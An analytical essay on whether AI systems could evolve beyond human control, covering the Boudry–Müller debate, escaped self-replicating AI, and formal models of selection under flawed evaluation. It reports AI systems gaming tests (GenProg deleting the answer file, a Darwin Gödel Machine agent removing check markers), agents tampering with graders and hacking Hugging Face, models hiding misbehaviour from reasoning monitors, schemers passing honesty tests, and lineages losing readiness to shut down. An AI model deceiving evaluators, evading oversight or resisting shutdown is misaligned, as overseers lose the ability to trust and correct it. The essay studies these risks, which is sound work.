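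Breeders could select for obedience as well as intelligence, as they have with sheepdogs, but they would then gain less intelligence than if they selected for it alone. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate versions of a system and wants to keep ten. If it selects only for ability, it can keep the top 1%. If it first narrows the field to the 100 most controllable candidates, and ability is unrelated to controllability, it has to keep the top 10% of those, which will be less able on average. If the most able candidates also tend to be the least controllable, the loss of ability is larger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that this trade-off between usefulness and controllability adds to the risk of breeding, and it would matter most to a developer with fast competitors.

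Manipulation does not always require intelligence. The rabies virus has no mind, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives this example to show that AI could be dangerous well before it matches human abilities. But the virus had a very long time to adapt to its hosts. A simple AI system would need many generations of selection on its effects on people, whereas a more intelligent one might work out how to manipulate them within hours.

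### Many breeders with different aims

Developers who publish a model's weights give up control over who copies and modifies it. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say that when users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which versions succeed, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology."

Boudry replies that most domestication had no central programme. Thousands of breeders of medieval crops and dogs made their own decisions, often without thinking about it. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, so they should be less likely to produce the same selfish, domineering kind of AI everywhere.

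Differences among breeders matter less for traits they all want. Shepherds, hunters and people who wanted company bred very different dogs, but none of them wanted a dog that bit its owner. Similarly, if fraudsters, armies and companies each breed AI, they will all want systems that are loyal to whoever runs them. This loyalty may not help anyone else, because the many kinds of systems they breed could include some that obey people with terrible aims.

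The traits being selected for can also change as a system moves from one group to another. Müller and colleagues point out that a company may select for docility, then a social media platform for engagement, and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry agrees that this could do harm but denies that it is blind evolution. He compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, where the harm comes from people's pursuit of profit. He thinks calling the resulting AI "selfish" would be like saying that poodle genes manipulate people into breeding fluffy dogs.

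This dispute is partly about words, but it affects which responses would work. Governments can pass laws against particular people's conduct if the harm comes from what those people want, but punishing people will do less good if harmful versions spread regardless of what anyone wants. The tobacco example suggests that harm can be serious even when it comes from what people want, since cigarettes sold well for decades while killing many of the customers who chose them.

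Boudry and Friederich give examples of industries that became safer despite competition. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete hard, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, the legal costs helped bankrupt the airline. Early critics of nuclear power expected competition to erode safety, but nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy.

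Boudry and Friederich also admit that AI differs from nuclear reactors and aircraft. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, and regulators can require protection against each. AI has too many uses for anyone to make such a list, and its developers understand far less about how it works inside. Boudry and Friederich say that this makes AI harder to make safe but gives no reason for selfishness to evolve. They may be right that opacity doesn't in itself favour selfishness, but it makes the causes of failures harder to identify and therefore harder to select against. Investigators could make flying safer because they usually found out why a plane had crashed.

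### Selecting on outward behaviour

Müller and colleagues say that tests of increasingly complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic". In biology, a phenotype is the set of traits an organism displays, as opposed to the genes that help produce them. Testers would see how a system behaves without knowing why, and might miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Boudry agrees that this is probably true and "not without risk", but says that it was normal in breeding until recently. Breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. Boudry and Friederich mention in their paper that breeding did sometimes go wrong. For example, new potato varieties often turned out to be poisonous because breeding had reactivated a dormant gene.

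All copies of an AI model share the same faults, so a fault in a popular model can harm many more people than a bad batch of potatoes or a dangerous dog. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation in a million. A developer that tests it in 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of seeing the problem. If the model then has 100 million conversations a day, the problem will occur about 100 times daily. The developer would need about three million test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming the tests resemble real use.

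Common behaviour can mislead breeders as well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. In many engineering projects, the researcher writes a fitness function, a rule that scores each candidate automatically, and the computer breeds from the highest scorers. To evolve a walking robot, for example, the researcher might score each design by how far it gets before it falls over. Such rules often seem to capture what the researcher wants but turn out to reward something else, and Lehman and colleagues compare the results to a genie that grants a wish exactly as it was worded.

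One of their stories concerns GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, a test graded each program by comparing its output with a file of correct answers. GenProg evolved a program that deleted the file. With no answers left to compare against, the test gave the program full marks.

GenProg was thoroughly domesticated, since it ran in its developers' environment, was graded by a rule they had written, and could not reproduce without them. They could also see what had happened and fix the test. The case is good evidence that breeders can select for something they don't want, but it isn't evidence that they will fail to notice. Whether they notice depends on how visible the trick is. A missing file is easy to spot, but a slightly misleading report from a system that knows more than its reader may not be.

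The GenProg case also weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's arguments. Critics of the domestication view say that a selfish AI might pretend to be docile to survive selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that this is close to circular, because only a system that is already selfish would have a reason to pretend. They add that such deception would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations without its developers responding effectively. The circularity objection works against deliberate pretence, but selection can produce deceptive behaviour without any selfish motive behind it. GenProg had no motives to conceal and cheated because cheating scored well. Boudry himself gives the example of moths whose wing patterns deceive predators although the moths have no idea what they are doing.

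The two sides also disagree about whether current models deceive anyone. Boudry thinks language models only continue stories. They learned from text by people, who lie, so they produce lies where a lie would fit, just as they produce declarations of love in a romance. He says deception in the biological sense requires the deceiver to gain something, and a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools people. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or training.

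Boudry's view is hard to reconcile with his claim in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that deception reduces an AI system's fitness, because companies retrain the model and select against the behaviour in later releases. If so, a model's influence on its successors does depend partly on whether people catch it deceiving them. Removing the deception that companies notice will probably reduce deception overall, as Boudry expects, but it will leave the deception they miss.

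### Eradication and resistance

Widespread use of antibiotics kills the most vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues expect the same to happen with evolving AI, arguing that any imperfect control measure will favour the systems best able to get around it. Boudry agrees, and compares the problem to Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who chops an enchanted broom in two, but both halves go on fetching water. If the brooms could evolve, each blow of the axe would also select for brooms that are harder to destroy.

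Suppose a million copies of an AI system have escaped, and one of them is good at hiding. Every week people remove 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones, and the survivors then multiply tenfold. The ordinary copies fall to a tenth of their number each week, while the hidden ones increase fivefold on average. After four weeks only about 725 copies remain, and about 625 of those are the hidden type. People would have good reason to think they were winning, because the total has fallen so far, but it passes a million again in the ninth week.

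The example also shows that control does not have to be perfect. If people removed more than 90% of the hidden copies each week, they would decline too, because tenfold growth could not make up the loss. Early action also helps. The first sweep has an even chance of removing the only hidden copy, and a population of a thousand would probably not have contained one. People have eradicated smallpox, though no other human disease. Imperfect control can therefore succeed, but it has to remove every variant faster than that variant can multiply, including variants that do not exist yet.

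Boudry thinks feral AI would lead to a lasting arms race rather than a catastrophe. In the decades that computer viruses have existed, defenders have always caught up before one infected every computer, and well-behaved AI systems could help hunt down the bad ones. This is a reasonable guess, but computer viruses are weaker evidence than they seem. Boudry notes that some can alter their own code, but most do not mutate. Once defenders block one of these, it stays blocked until a human programmer writes a new version, while an AI system that could rewrite itself would not have to wait for a programmer.

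### The "Wuhan moment" and how close it is

Müller and colleagues ask whether AI is approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry found the comparison overblown. The virus that causes COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in bats and other animals for hundreds of millions of years and had replicated successfully many times before it reached people. AI systems, by contrast, have been domesticated for their whole history.

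Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood them. The similarity they meant was that, before the pandemic, people knew the routes by which new animal diseases could arise and could have restricted them with stricter regulation. A third version appears in *AI wetenschappen en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a press release from KVAB, the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, which describes a moment when AI agents unintentionally endanger the world and people can no longer stop them quickly.

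Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes to a pandemic in advance. Many epidemiologists expected the next one to be influenza, and a ban on markets selling exotic animals would have made a new disease less likely without ruling it out. He thinks it will be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems might cause trouble. This is a good criticism of the comparison, but it does not reduce the danger. If people can't foresee how these systems might escape, they have more reason to restrict all self-replicating AI.

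Boudry's point about evolutionary history is more important. A virus needs a long history of selection because it cannot design anything. A language model has no such history, but it can read about computer security and write new code, so it may not need to evolve the ability to spread. The reply to Boudry cites Pan and colleagues' experiment, in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and a 2026 study in which AI systems did so by breaking into other computers. Müller and colleagues accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but say that it could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin. They were more cautious in their April paper. According to The Brighter Side of News, they wrote that no known agent was capable of full self-replication and that people still provided everything AI systems need to keep running.

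The two statements are consistent if "full" replication includes finding computers and paying for them. Self-copying tests skip most of that, so they show that one barrier to an ecosystem scenario has weakened but provide little evidence about the others. In a letter to PNAS, Boudry argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close the danger is. He is probably right on the evidence about evolution, since nobody has seen a population of AI systems competing and evolving outside human control. But how soon the danger arrives may depend mostly on how fast individual systems become more capable, which is a separate question from whether they evolve.

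### How long tameness would last

A reader of Boudry's essay commented that escaped AI could only be feral, like a dog without an owner, and never wild, like a wolf, because people would have shaped it before it got away. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, the reader wrote, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. The reader concluded that AI bred to be docile would probably keep much of its docility after an escape.

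Research on feral animals supports part of this. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how animals and plants return to the wild, says that domestication can change organisms in ways that make it harder for them to thrive there. An AI equivalent is a model that depends on expensive chips and on somebody paying for its electricity. But the review also says that domestication is not always one-way, and that feral populations have sometimes shown this, to people's great frustration. Domestication therefore does not guarantee failure in the wild, though this does not imply that feral animals turn back into their wild ancestors.

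How long docility lasted would depend on how much it reduced the number of descendants a system left. Suppose 99% of the escaped systems are docile and the other 1% leave 10% more descendants per generation. Docile systems would then fall to half of the population after about 48 generations, or after about seven if the others left twice as many descendants. A polite way of writing would barely reduce a system's descendants and might survive for a long time. A readiness to shut down when asked is probably the part of docility that people would most want an escaped population to keep, but also the part it would lose first, because a system that shut down would leave no more descendants.

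Dogs are a poor guide to the timing because they take many months to produce a generation, while agent programs can change within hours. Centuries of experience with feral dogs might correspond to a few weeks for AI. Training for docility could still give people time to find the copies if they acted quickly.

Boudry and Friederich also raise the possibility that AI systems free of human control would plan their own development rather than evolve blindly. It is hard to see why intelligent systems would rely on a process as clumsy as trial and error. This is plausible, but it offers little reassurance about premise 4, because AI systems rather than people would be doing the breeding. And unless one system controlled all the others, lineages with different plans would still compete, so selection between them would continue.

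### Restricting AI reproduction

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues mainly recommend keeping AI reproduction under central human control, which "needs to be absolute and complete". They want human approval before a system can deploy itself or set itself up on a new computer. They would also have people treat variants of a model as genetic material, tracking where each came from and reviewing add-ons and merged models before release. Routine tests would look for deception, so that deceptive variants are selected against. They aim to break the evolutionary process at whichever step people can intervene in: copying, inheritance or selection.

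Boudry, the main critic of the evolutionary argument, supports a narrower measure proposed by its recent defenders. In *What Does AI Want?* he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, because a few million generations of competition could make even a mindless replicator very harmful. The two sides therefore agree on the policy most directly aimed at uncontrolled evolution, though they disagree about how much else to restrict.

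Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since the damage might include the collapse of society, they think people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that this kind of reasoning leaves out the harm of doing without a technology. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the pandemic because of a risk of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment.

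His objection is stronger against some measures than others. Few useful products need to copy themselves across the internet without permission, so we would lose little by banning agents that do. Absolute central control would do much more harm. It would presumably end the publication of model weights, because nobody can control the reproduction of a file that anyone can download. It would also give enormous power to whoever held the control. A small chance of disaster is enough to justify the ban, but the experiments so far are not enough to justify central control.

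Neither measure would be reliable on its own. Boudry thinks AI will plausibly go feral at some point regardless of the rules, by accident or because someone wants it to. Sandboxes may fail too. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post about the April paper, asks whether an evolved system might trick its testers into believing it was safe to release. Escaping a sandbox may not require evolution. According to one of Boudry's readers, a system running on OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

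Any rule also needs a way to tell which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, say that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to govern until someone turns it into something regulators can measure. They propose that assessors check an AI system, together with the software around it, for five properties:

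- It can copy itself or start new instances without help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, further training or merging models.
- Something selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, user engagement, sales or success at evading removal.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser, cloud computing or a robot.

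Ordinary AI products already have some of these properties. An assistant with a memory and a browser has two, and it gains a third if its developer compares versions by how much people use them. An assessment that treated any single property as a warning sign would therefore apply to much of the industry, so the combination matters more. An agent that could both copy itself to new machines and vary would be a clear warning sign, even if neither ability had improved. None of the earlier experiments tested this combination.

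Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, covering changes to prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Developers could release an agent only if it could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. It would also have to pass preplanned shutdown tests under conditions that differ from its training. Independent logs would record its riskier actions.

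Most of these are yes-or-no requirements rather than numerical thresholds. Rana and Singh do not say, for instance, how many unsupervised copies or how much variation would be too much. Yes-or-no rules are easier to enforce, but they leave open what to do about systems that gradually acquire all five properties. Signatures also work only on computers that check them, and an escaped system would look for computers that don't. The records may be more useful than the prohibitions, because they would show people what a breeding programme had selected for while they could still change it.

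## How flawed evaluation steers selection

Even if people had complete control over which AI systems reproduce, they would still have to judge which ones are worth copying. Two formal models from 2026 examine what happens when that judgment is flawed. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that keep improving towards the wrong target.

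In Harris's model, evaluators want to reward capability, but a system can also gain points by misleading them. Suppose an honest system has a capability of 8 and gains nothing from deception, while a deceptive system has a capability of 7 but gains 3 points by making its work look better than it is. The evaluators score them 8 and 10 and allocate computing power in proportion, so each system's score is also its fitness.

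### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

Harris begins with a standard result from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, which gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next:

change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*F*, *z*) + E(*z*′ − *z*).

Here *z* is a system's value for the trait, *f* is its fitness, *F* is the population's average fitness, and *z*′ is the average value of the trait among the system's successors. The selection term, Cov(*f*/*F*, *z*), is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to have more descendants. E(*z*′ − *z*), which Harris calls the mutation term, is the average difference in the trait between successors and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of descendants.

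Suppose half the systems in the population are honest and half are deceptive. Average fitness is then 9, average capability is 7.5 and average deception is 1.5. The selection term is about −0.06 for capability and +0.17 for deception, because the deceptive systems are less capable but have more descendants. If successors are exactly like their parents, average capability falls to 7.44. But if every system designs successors that are 0.1 more capable than itself, the mutation term adds 0.1 and average capability rises by about 0.04. Developers could therefore see average capability rise every generation even though their own choices were lowering it.

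Fitness is itself a trait, so the equation also applies to fitness. If successors inherit their parents' fitness exactly, the mutation term is zero, which leaves

change in average fitness = Var(*f*)/*F*.

This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls. In the example the variance is 1, and average fitness rises from 9 to 9.11.

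Fisher's theorem is a reasonable approximation when mutations are rare and successors closely resemble their parents, but an AI system that designs its successor might change almost everything at once. If redesign lowered fitness by an average of 1, the loss would be nine times as large as the gain from selection. Redesign could also raise fitness by far more than selection does, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether average fitness will rise or fall in such a lineage.

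Large changes can prevent the fittest design from taking over. Suppose one design has a fitness of 10 but 40% of its successors fail completely, while another has a fitness of 8 and only 10% of its successors fail. The first design's working descendants multiply by 6 each generation and the second's by 7.2, so the design with the lower fitness takes over. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments in which viruses behaved this way. People who breed AI by score alone could therefore end up with systems other than the ones they scored highest.

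### A tree of possible programs

To allow for large changes, Harris replaces random mutation with an infinite tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the programs it might design. Two sets of numbers determine what happens:

- *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* designs program *n*. It depends on how *m* works, and people do not control it.
- *f*ₘ is the fitness of program *m*, meaning the computing that people allocate to its descendants.

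The amount of program *n* in the next generation is the sum, over all possible parents *m*, of *Q*ₙₘ × *f*ₘ × the current amount of *m*.

Branches never rejoin, so a lineage never returns to an earlier program. Harris defends this by pointing to the huge number of possible programs. The number of programs that fit in one terabyte has more than two trillion digits. Almost all of them would crash or do nothing, but the number that could design successors might still be very large.

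Fitness need not rise on such a tree. In the simplest case, each program has only one possible successor, and fitness falls from 8 to 4 to 2 and so on. People control how much computing power to hand out, but they have no better program to give it to. Harris suggests one reason even a capable system might design worse successors: a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards later success.

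Because of this, a program's own fitness is a poor guide to how well its lineage will do. Harris instead uses the lineage exponent, the factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation over the long run. It is the geometric mean of the descendants' average fitness in each generation. If that average alternates between 2 and 8, the exponent is 4, because the lineage multiplies by 16 every two generations. A lineage with a steady fitness of 4.5 would overtake it, even though 4.5 is less than 5, the ordinary average of 2 and 8.

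A program's lineage exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, since all its descendants are also the ancestor's descendants. If all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, even if it grows quickly for a while. Evaluators can measure how well a system performs today, but its lineage exponent depends on successors that nobody has seen yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents by their descendants, which is a rough attempt to deal with this problem.

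### When fitness does rise

Harris proves that fitness rises to the highest reachable value under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability, η (eta), of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies like itself. Harris calls the second condition η-locking.

Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 10 and η is 5%. Eventually the tree produces a program with a fitness of, say, 9.8, and its locked copies multiply by 9.8 every generation. Programs with a fitness of 9.6 or less multiply by at most 9.6. Unlocked programs may have a fitness of up to 10, but at least 5% of their successors are locked copies, so the unlocked part of the population multiplies by at most 9.5. The locked copies with a fitness above 9.6 therefore outgrow everything else. The same reasoning works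 for thresholds closer and closer to 10, so almost the whole population ends up near the maximum.

A weaker condition, η-preservation, requires only that each program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness may oscillate forever.

η-locking is less exotic than it sounds, because developers routinely keep old versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive did something similar by keeping working agents available even when their descendants turned out worse. A locked copy is also a perfect form of goal preservation. It keeps everything about the original, including any flaws the evaluators missed.

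Without an upper limit on fitness, a new program can be so successful that it swamps all earlier locked copies, even if most of its successors are useless. With η at 5%, nearly 95% of the population could be useless at some moments while average fitness kept reaching new highs. People could impose a limit by capping the computing power available to each program's descendants, and Harris suggests that bounded fitness may help keep self-designing AI aligned.

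High fitness is not necessarily good for people. Harris assumes that a program's usefulness cannot be fully predicted from its fitness. If the average usefulness at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, the population's expected usefulness settles at the average for the highest reachable fitness, which could be low. This result fails if there is no limit to how much harm a program can do. Even with a limit, rare disasters can outweigh the benefits of ordinary programs. If an ordinary program is worth 1 unit to people and one program in a million does 10 million units of harm, the average program is worth about −9 units.

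### Selection for deceiving evaluators

Suppose the honest and deceptive systems from the earlier example start out equally common and copy themselves exactly. After *t* generations, the ratio of deceptive to honest systems is (10/8)^*t*, which is about 9 to 1 after ten generations. Over the same period, the average score rises from 9 to 9.8, while average capability falls from 7.5 to 7.1. Evaluators who relied on the scores would think the breeding programme was going well.

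Harris's theorem assumes η-locking, bounded fitness, and additive points for capability and deception. It also assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so that a deceptive system is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Under these conditions, both approach their highest reachable values.

In the example, the best reachable system has a capability of 8 and gains 3 points from deception, for a score of 11. This system scores 10% higher than the deceptive system with a score of 10, so it would eventually replace that one. The loss of capability is therefore temporary, and selection eventually produces systems that are as capable as honest breeding would have made them but also as deceptive as the weaknesses of their evaluators allow.

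The assumption that capability and deception are independent probably does not hold in practice. If systems must divide limited effort between doing good work and making work look good, selection favours whichever earns more points per hour. If an hour of real work earned 1 point and an hour of deception earned 1.5, selection would push systems towards pure deception and permanently reduce their capability. If an hour of deception earned only half a point, selection would favour real work. Capability and deception might also reinforce each other, since a more capable system can better predict what its evaluators will believe.

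The result also requires deception to increase fitness overall. In the example, people could reverse the deceptive system's advantage by finding and removing more than 20% of such systems each generation, because 80% of 10 is 8. Harris's model has no auditors who learn from experience, and Harris acknowledges that its AI systems do not communicate, form coalitions, merge code or adjust their designs to what evaluators reward. Auditors who learn could make deception less advantageous than the model assumes, while AI systems that study their evaluators could make it more advantageous. Merging code would also let a successful trick pass from one lineage to another.

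Some experiments suggest that deception can help AI agents win. In Ying and colleagues' bidding contests, GPT-5's instructions did not mention deception, yet a single revision of its strategy raised its share of contracts won from 6% to 48% and the share of its turns containing a lie from 64% to 78%. The new strategy may have been better in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from lying. When the researchers steered the agents towards honesty instead, Gemini-2.5-Pro won every contract, and only about 40% of its turns contained lies. This does not show that an agent can win by lying less, because Gemini-2.5-Pro still averaged more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised their strategies without steering.

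When Ying and colleagues steered the systems towards deception, asking them whether they had lied became less reliable. Two models then failed to recognise about 30% of the lies that an auditing model had found. After revisions without this steering, all the models recognised every lie the auditing model had found.

Punishing visible deception can make deception harder to detect. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In Harris's terms, the penalty lowered the fitness only of detectable deception.

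*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies similar reasoning within a single system, where training strengthens whichever tendencies lead to high reward. If a system can sometimes earn more reward by disobeying its developers than by obeying them, the motives they intended do not earn the most reward. A system that wants only reward could do better. So could a "schemer", which has a different long-term goal and behaves well so that its developers will deploy it. A collection of narrow habits might do as well as either if it fit every training task.

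Developers can try to tell reward-seekers from schemers with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that wants only reward will accept and reveal itself. A schemer has reason to refuse, because accepting would reduce its chances of deployment. The test therefore removes reward-seekers but leaves schemers, which are more dangerous, unless developers have another way to detect them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that systems with nearly identical behaviour in training can behave very differently once deployed, depending on their motives. It also says that the behavioral selection model leaves out how systems might change their motives by reflecting on them.

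Real systems may also fall well short of maximum fitness. Many current models probably finish training without learning some forms of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because they never happened to try them. Harris's theorem describes the limit after unlimited generations but doesn't specify how long it takes to get there. Over the next few years, the starting point of AI systems may matter as much as the direction of selection.

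### Faster progress towards the wrong target

Flawed evaluation can steer a lineage toward the wrong behavior even without deception. In Lo and Zhao's model, every copy of an agent chooses between two actions in each generation. Only one action succeeds, the same one for every copy, and only the copies that chose it reproduce. Brennan and colleagues apply this model to a choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct that conflicts with it.

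Suppose completing the task succeeds with probability *p* and a share *f* of the copies choose it. If each successful copy leaves *m* offspring, the lineage's expected log growth per generation is

log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. If *p* is 0.9, a copy that always completes the task succeeds 90% of the time, while one that follows the rule 10% of the time succeeds only 82% of the time. But if every copy always completed the task, the lineage would die out the first time the environment rewarded the rule. Dividing the copies between the two actions lets some survive whichever action is rewarded.

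Lo and Zhao call the growth a lineage loses by behaving differently from the optimum its growth regret:

*R* = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when *f* equals *p*, and for small errors it grows roughly with the square of the error.

Now suppose the true optimum is 0.9 but an evaluator rewards agents for getting close to 0.6. The agents generate variants of themselves, keep whichever the evaluator prefers and learn from it, so their behaviour converges on 0.6. Their growth regret is then

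0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226.

The lineage loses 0.226 in log growth each generation as long as the evaluator's target stays the same. Its growth factor per generation is typically about 80% of what it would be with the right behaviour. After ten generations, the lineage is about a tenth of the size it could have been.

The agents' starting point may affect whether anyone notices the mistake. If they start at 0.3, moving to the target of 0.6 reduces their true regret from 0.79 to 0.226, so the evaluator seems to work, and does help until they reach the target. If they start at 0.8, moving to the same target raises their true regret from 0.037 to 0.226, even though they steadily improve by the evaluator's measure. People can therefore come to trust a flawed evaluator because it helps early systems, then make later, better systems worse by using it.

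Lo and Zhao prove that when an evaluator's target is wrong, more search only brings agents to it sooner. Suppose a variant can close up to half of the remaining distance to the target, and learning then closes 10% of what is left. After five generations, an agent that tries one variant per generation has closed about 86% of the original distance on average, and one that tries ten has closed about 97%. The rate of improvement, measured against the evaluator's target, is exactly what it would be if that target were right.

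Lo and Zhao simulated a population adapting to a correct target, starting with one well-adapted individual in 10,000. Reducing the population's regret to 1% of its initial value took about 145 generations with natural selection alone, 22 with inherited learning, and 6.2 when agents also tried one variant per generation. If the target is wrong, self-directed improvement can therefore adapt a lineage to it long before natural selection would have had much effect.

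The misdirected lineage never recovers from the loss, but the population may. If another lineage already behaves optimally and keeps doing so, it grows faster and eventually takes over. If it starts at one in 10,000, it would typically need about 41 generations to catch up with a lineage stuck at 0.6. Smaller evaluation errors do less damage per generation but last much longer. If the evaluator's target were 0.85, the regret would be only 0.011, but catching up would take about 850 generations.

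This kind of correction works only if reproduction depends on real outcomes instead of the evaluator's scores. In a breeding programme, the scores alone may determine which lineages reproduce, and then the lineage with the better behaviour has no advantage. A deeper problem is that the "true" optimum in the model is whatever makes a lineage grow fastest, which may not be best for people. Lo and Zhao examine that question in their other model, in which humans and AI evolve together.

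Lo and Zhao acknowledge that learning ability, the amount of search and the evaluator's target all stay fixed across generations in this model. Systems that became better at improving themselves would reach a wrong target even faster. But if people noticed the mistake and moved the target from 0.6 to 0.9, agents with more search would also correct themselves faster. The harm from fast search therefore depends on how quickly people notice mistakes and whether they can still change the target. The theorem gives good reason to check the evaluators, but less reason to avoid search.

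### Whether objective tasks would help

Harris suggests basing reproduction on performance in well-defined computational tasks instead of on human judgement. Selection would then not specifically favour deceiving people, because their opinions would not affect how many descendants a system has. Harris concedes that systems could still exploit flaws in the tasks.

The proposal works best for tasks whose results a machine can check. Lo and Zhao mention the roughly 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents reached their proposed solution in about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours writing it out and verifying it in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof and rejects invalid arguments, however persuasive.

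Many automated tests are easier to fool. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by tampering with the test, much as GenProg had deleted the file of correct answers. The test checked whether agents had really used their tools or only claimed to, and the agent removed the markers needed for that check. According to an investigation that Brennan and colleagues cite, much of the agents' activity in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in summer 2026 went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The agents later broke into Hugging Face, which Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) also traces to cheating on a test. Brennan and colleagues caution that this doesn't show how the agents acquired the behaviour, so it is not direct evidence of selection.

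An evaluator that relies on a system's own claims can reward deception, whether the evaluator is a person or a machine. In Ying and colleagues' bidding contests, the client was a language model, and bidders could still win by lying to it. Harris's proposal therefore needs objective tests that check results directly, which rules out much of what companies want AI to do, such as giving advice or managing staff.

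A test that nobody could cheat on might still reward the wrong thing. Brennan and colleagues cite two older works on human organisations. Steven Kerr described in 1975 how organisations often reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for easily measured work can draw effort away from other valuable work. A hospital that bred AI systems by how many patients they processed might get fast systems that didn't take the time to answer patients' questions, even if no system cheated or deceived anyone.

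In Brennan and colleagues' model, an environment that rewards only completed tasks favours agents that always put the task first. A rule of conduct with a fixed weight does not fully solve this, because a valuable enough task can outweigh it. Agents that learn from what people reward do better, and eventually strike the balance that people reward in each situation. But later training on tasks alone can undo what they learned, and a badly designed environment would teach bad conduct just as effectively.

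Purely objective tasks can remove a selection pressure toward deception without favoring systems that are good for people, and the Price equation helps explain why. If deception has no effect on a system's score, selection no longer increases it directly. But if concern for people has no effect on the score either, selection does not maintain it, and its average level depends on how systems happen to design their successors. If concern for people takes time or rules out shortcuts that would raise the score, its selection term is negative, meaning that selection acts to reduce it.

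Developers could use objective tasks to select for capability and let people veto systems that behave badly. The veto would reintroduce human judgement, but it would also create some selection for systems that behave badly without being caught. Developers could limit this selection by keeping some tests secret and rarely using their results to decide which systems reproduce. But a test can influence the population only if it affects reproduction, and the more often it does, the more strongly it selects for systems that merely pass it.

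## When selection would favour AIs that help people

People can influence which AI systems reproduce by testing them. They can also give more help to the systems that have helped them, but this works only while the systems need something from people, and premise 5 is that they eventually won't. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao test Butler's idea that machines would treat people kindly for as long as they depended on them. They find that dependence can lead selection to favour AI systems that help people, but only under demanding conditions.

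The individuals in the model are instances, each a fixed amount of computing that can run one copy of an AI model. Instances that inherit the same policy, such as the copies of one company's model, form a lineage. In each generation, an aligned instance uses some of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public health work, and the rest to produce more instances. A self-directed instance uses all its resources to produce more instances. "Aligned" describes what an instance does, whatever its motives. The inherited policy sets the share of a lineage's instances that are aligned.

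Occasionally a shock hits every instance at once, such as a fault in shared weights, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Afterwards, an instance leaves descendants only if people restore it or the lineage can restore itself. People try to restore the instances that helped them, but they sometimes misjudge which ones did.

### Why benefits to everyone are not enough

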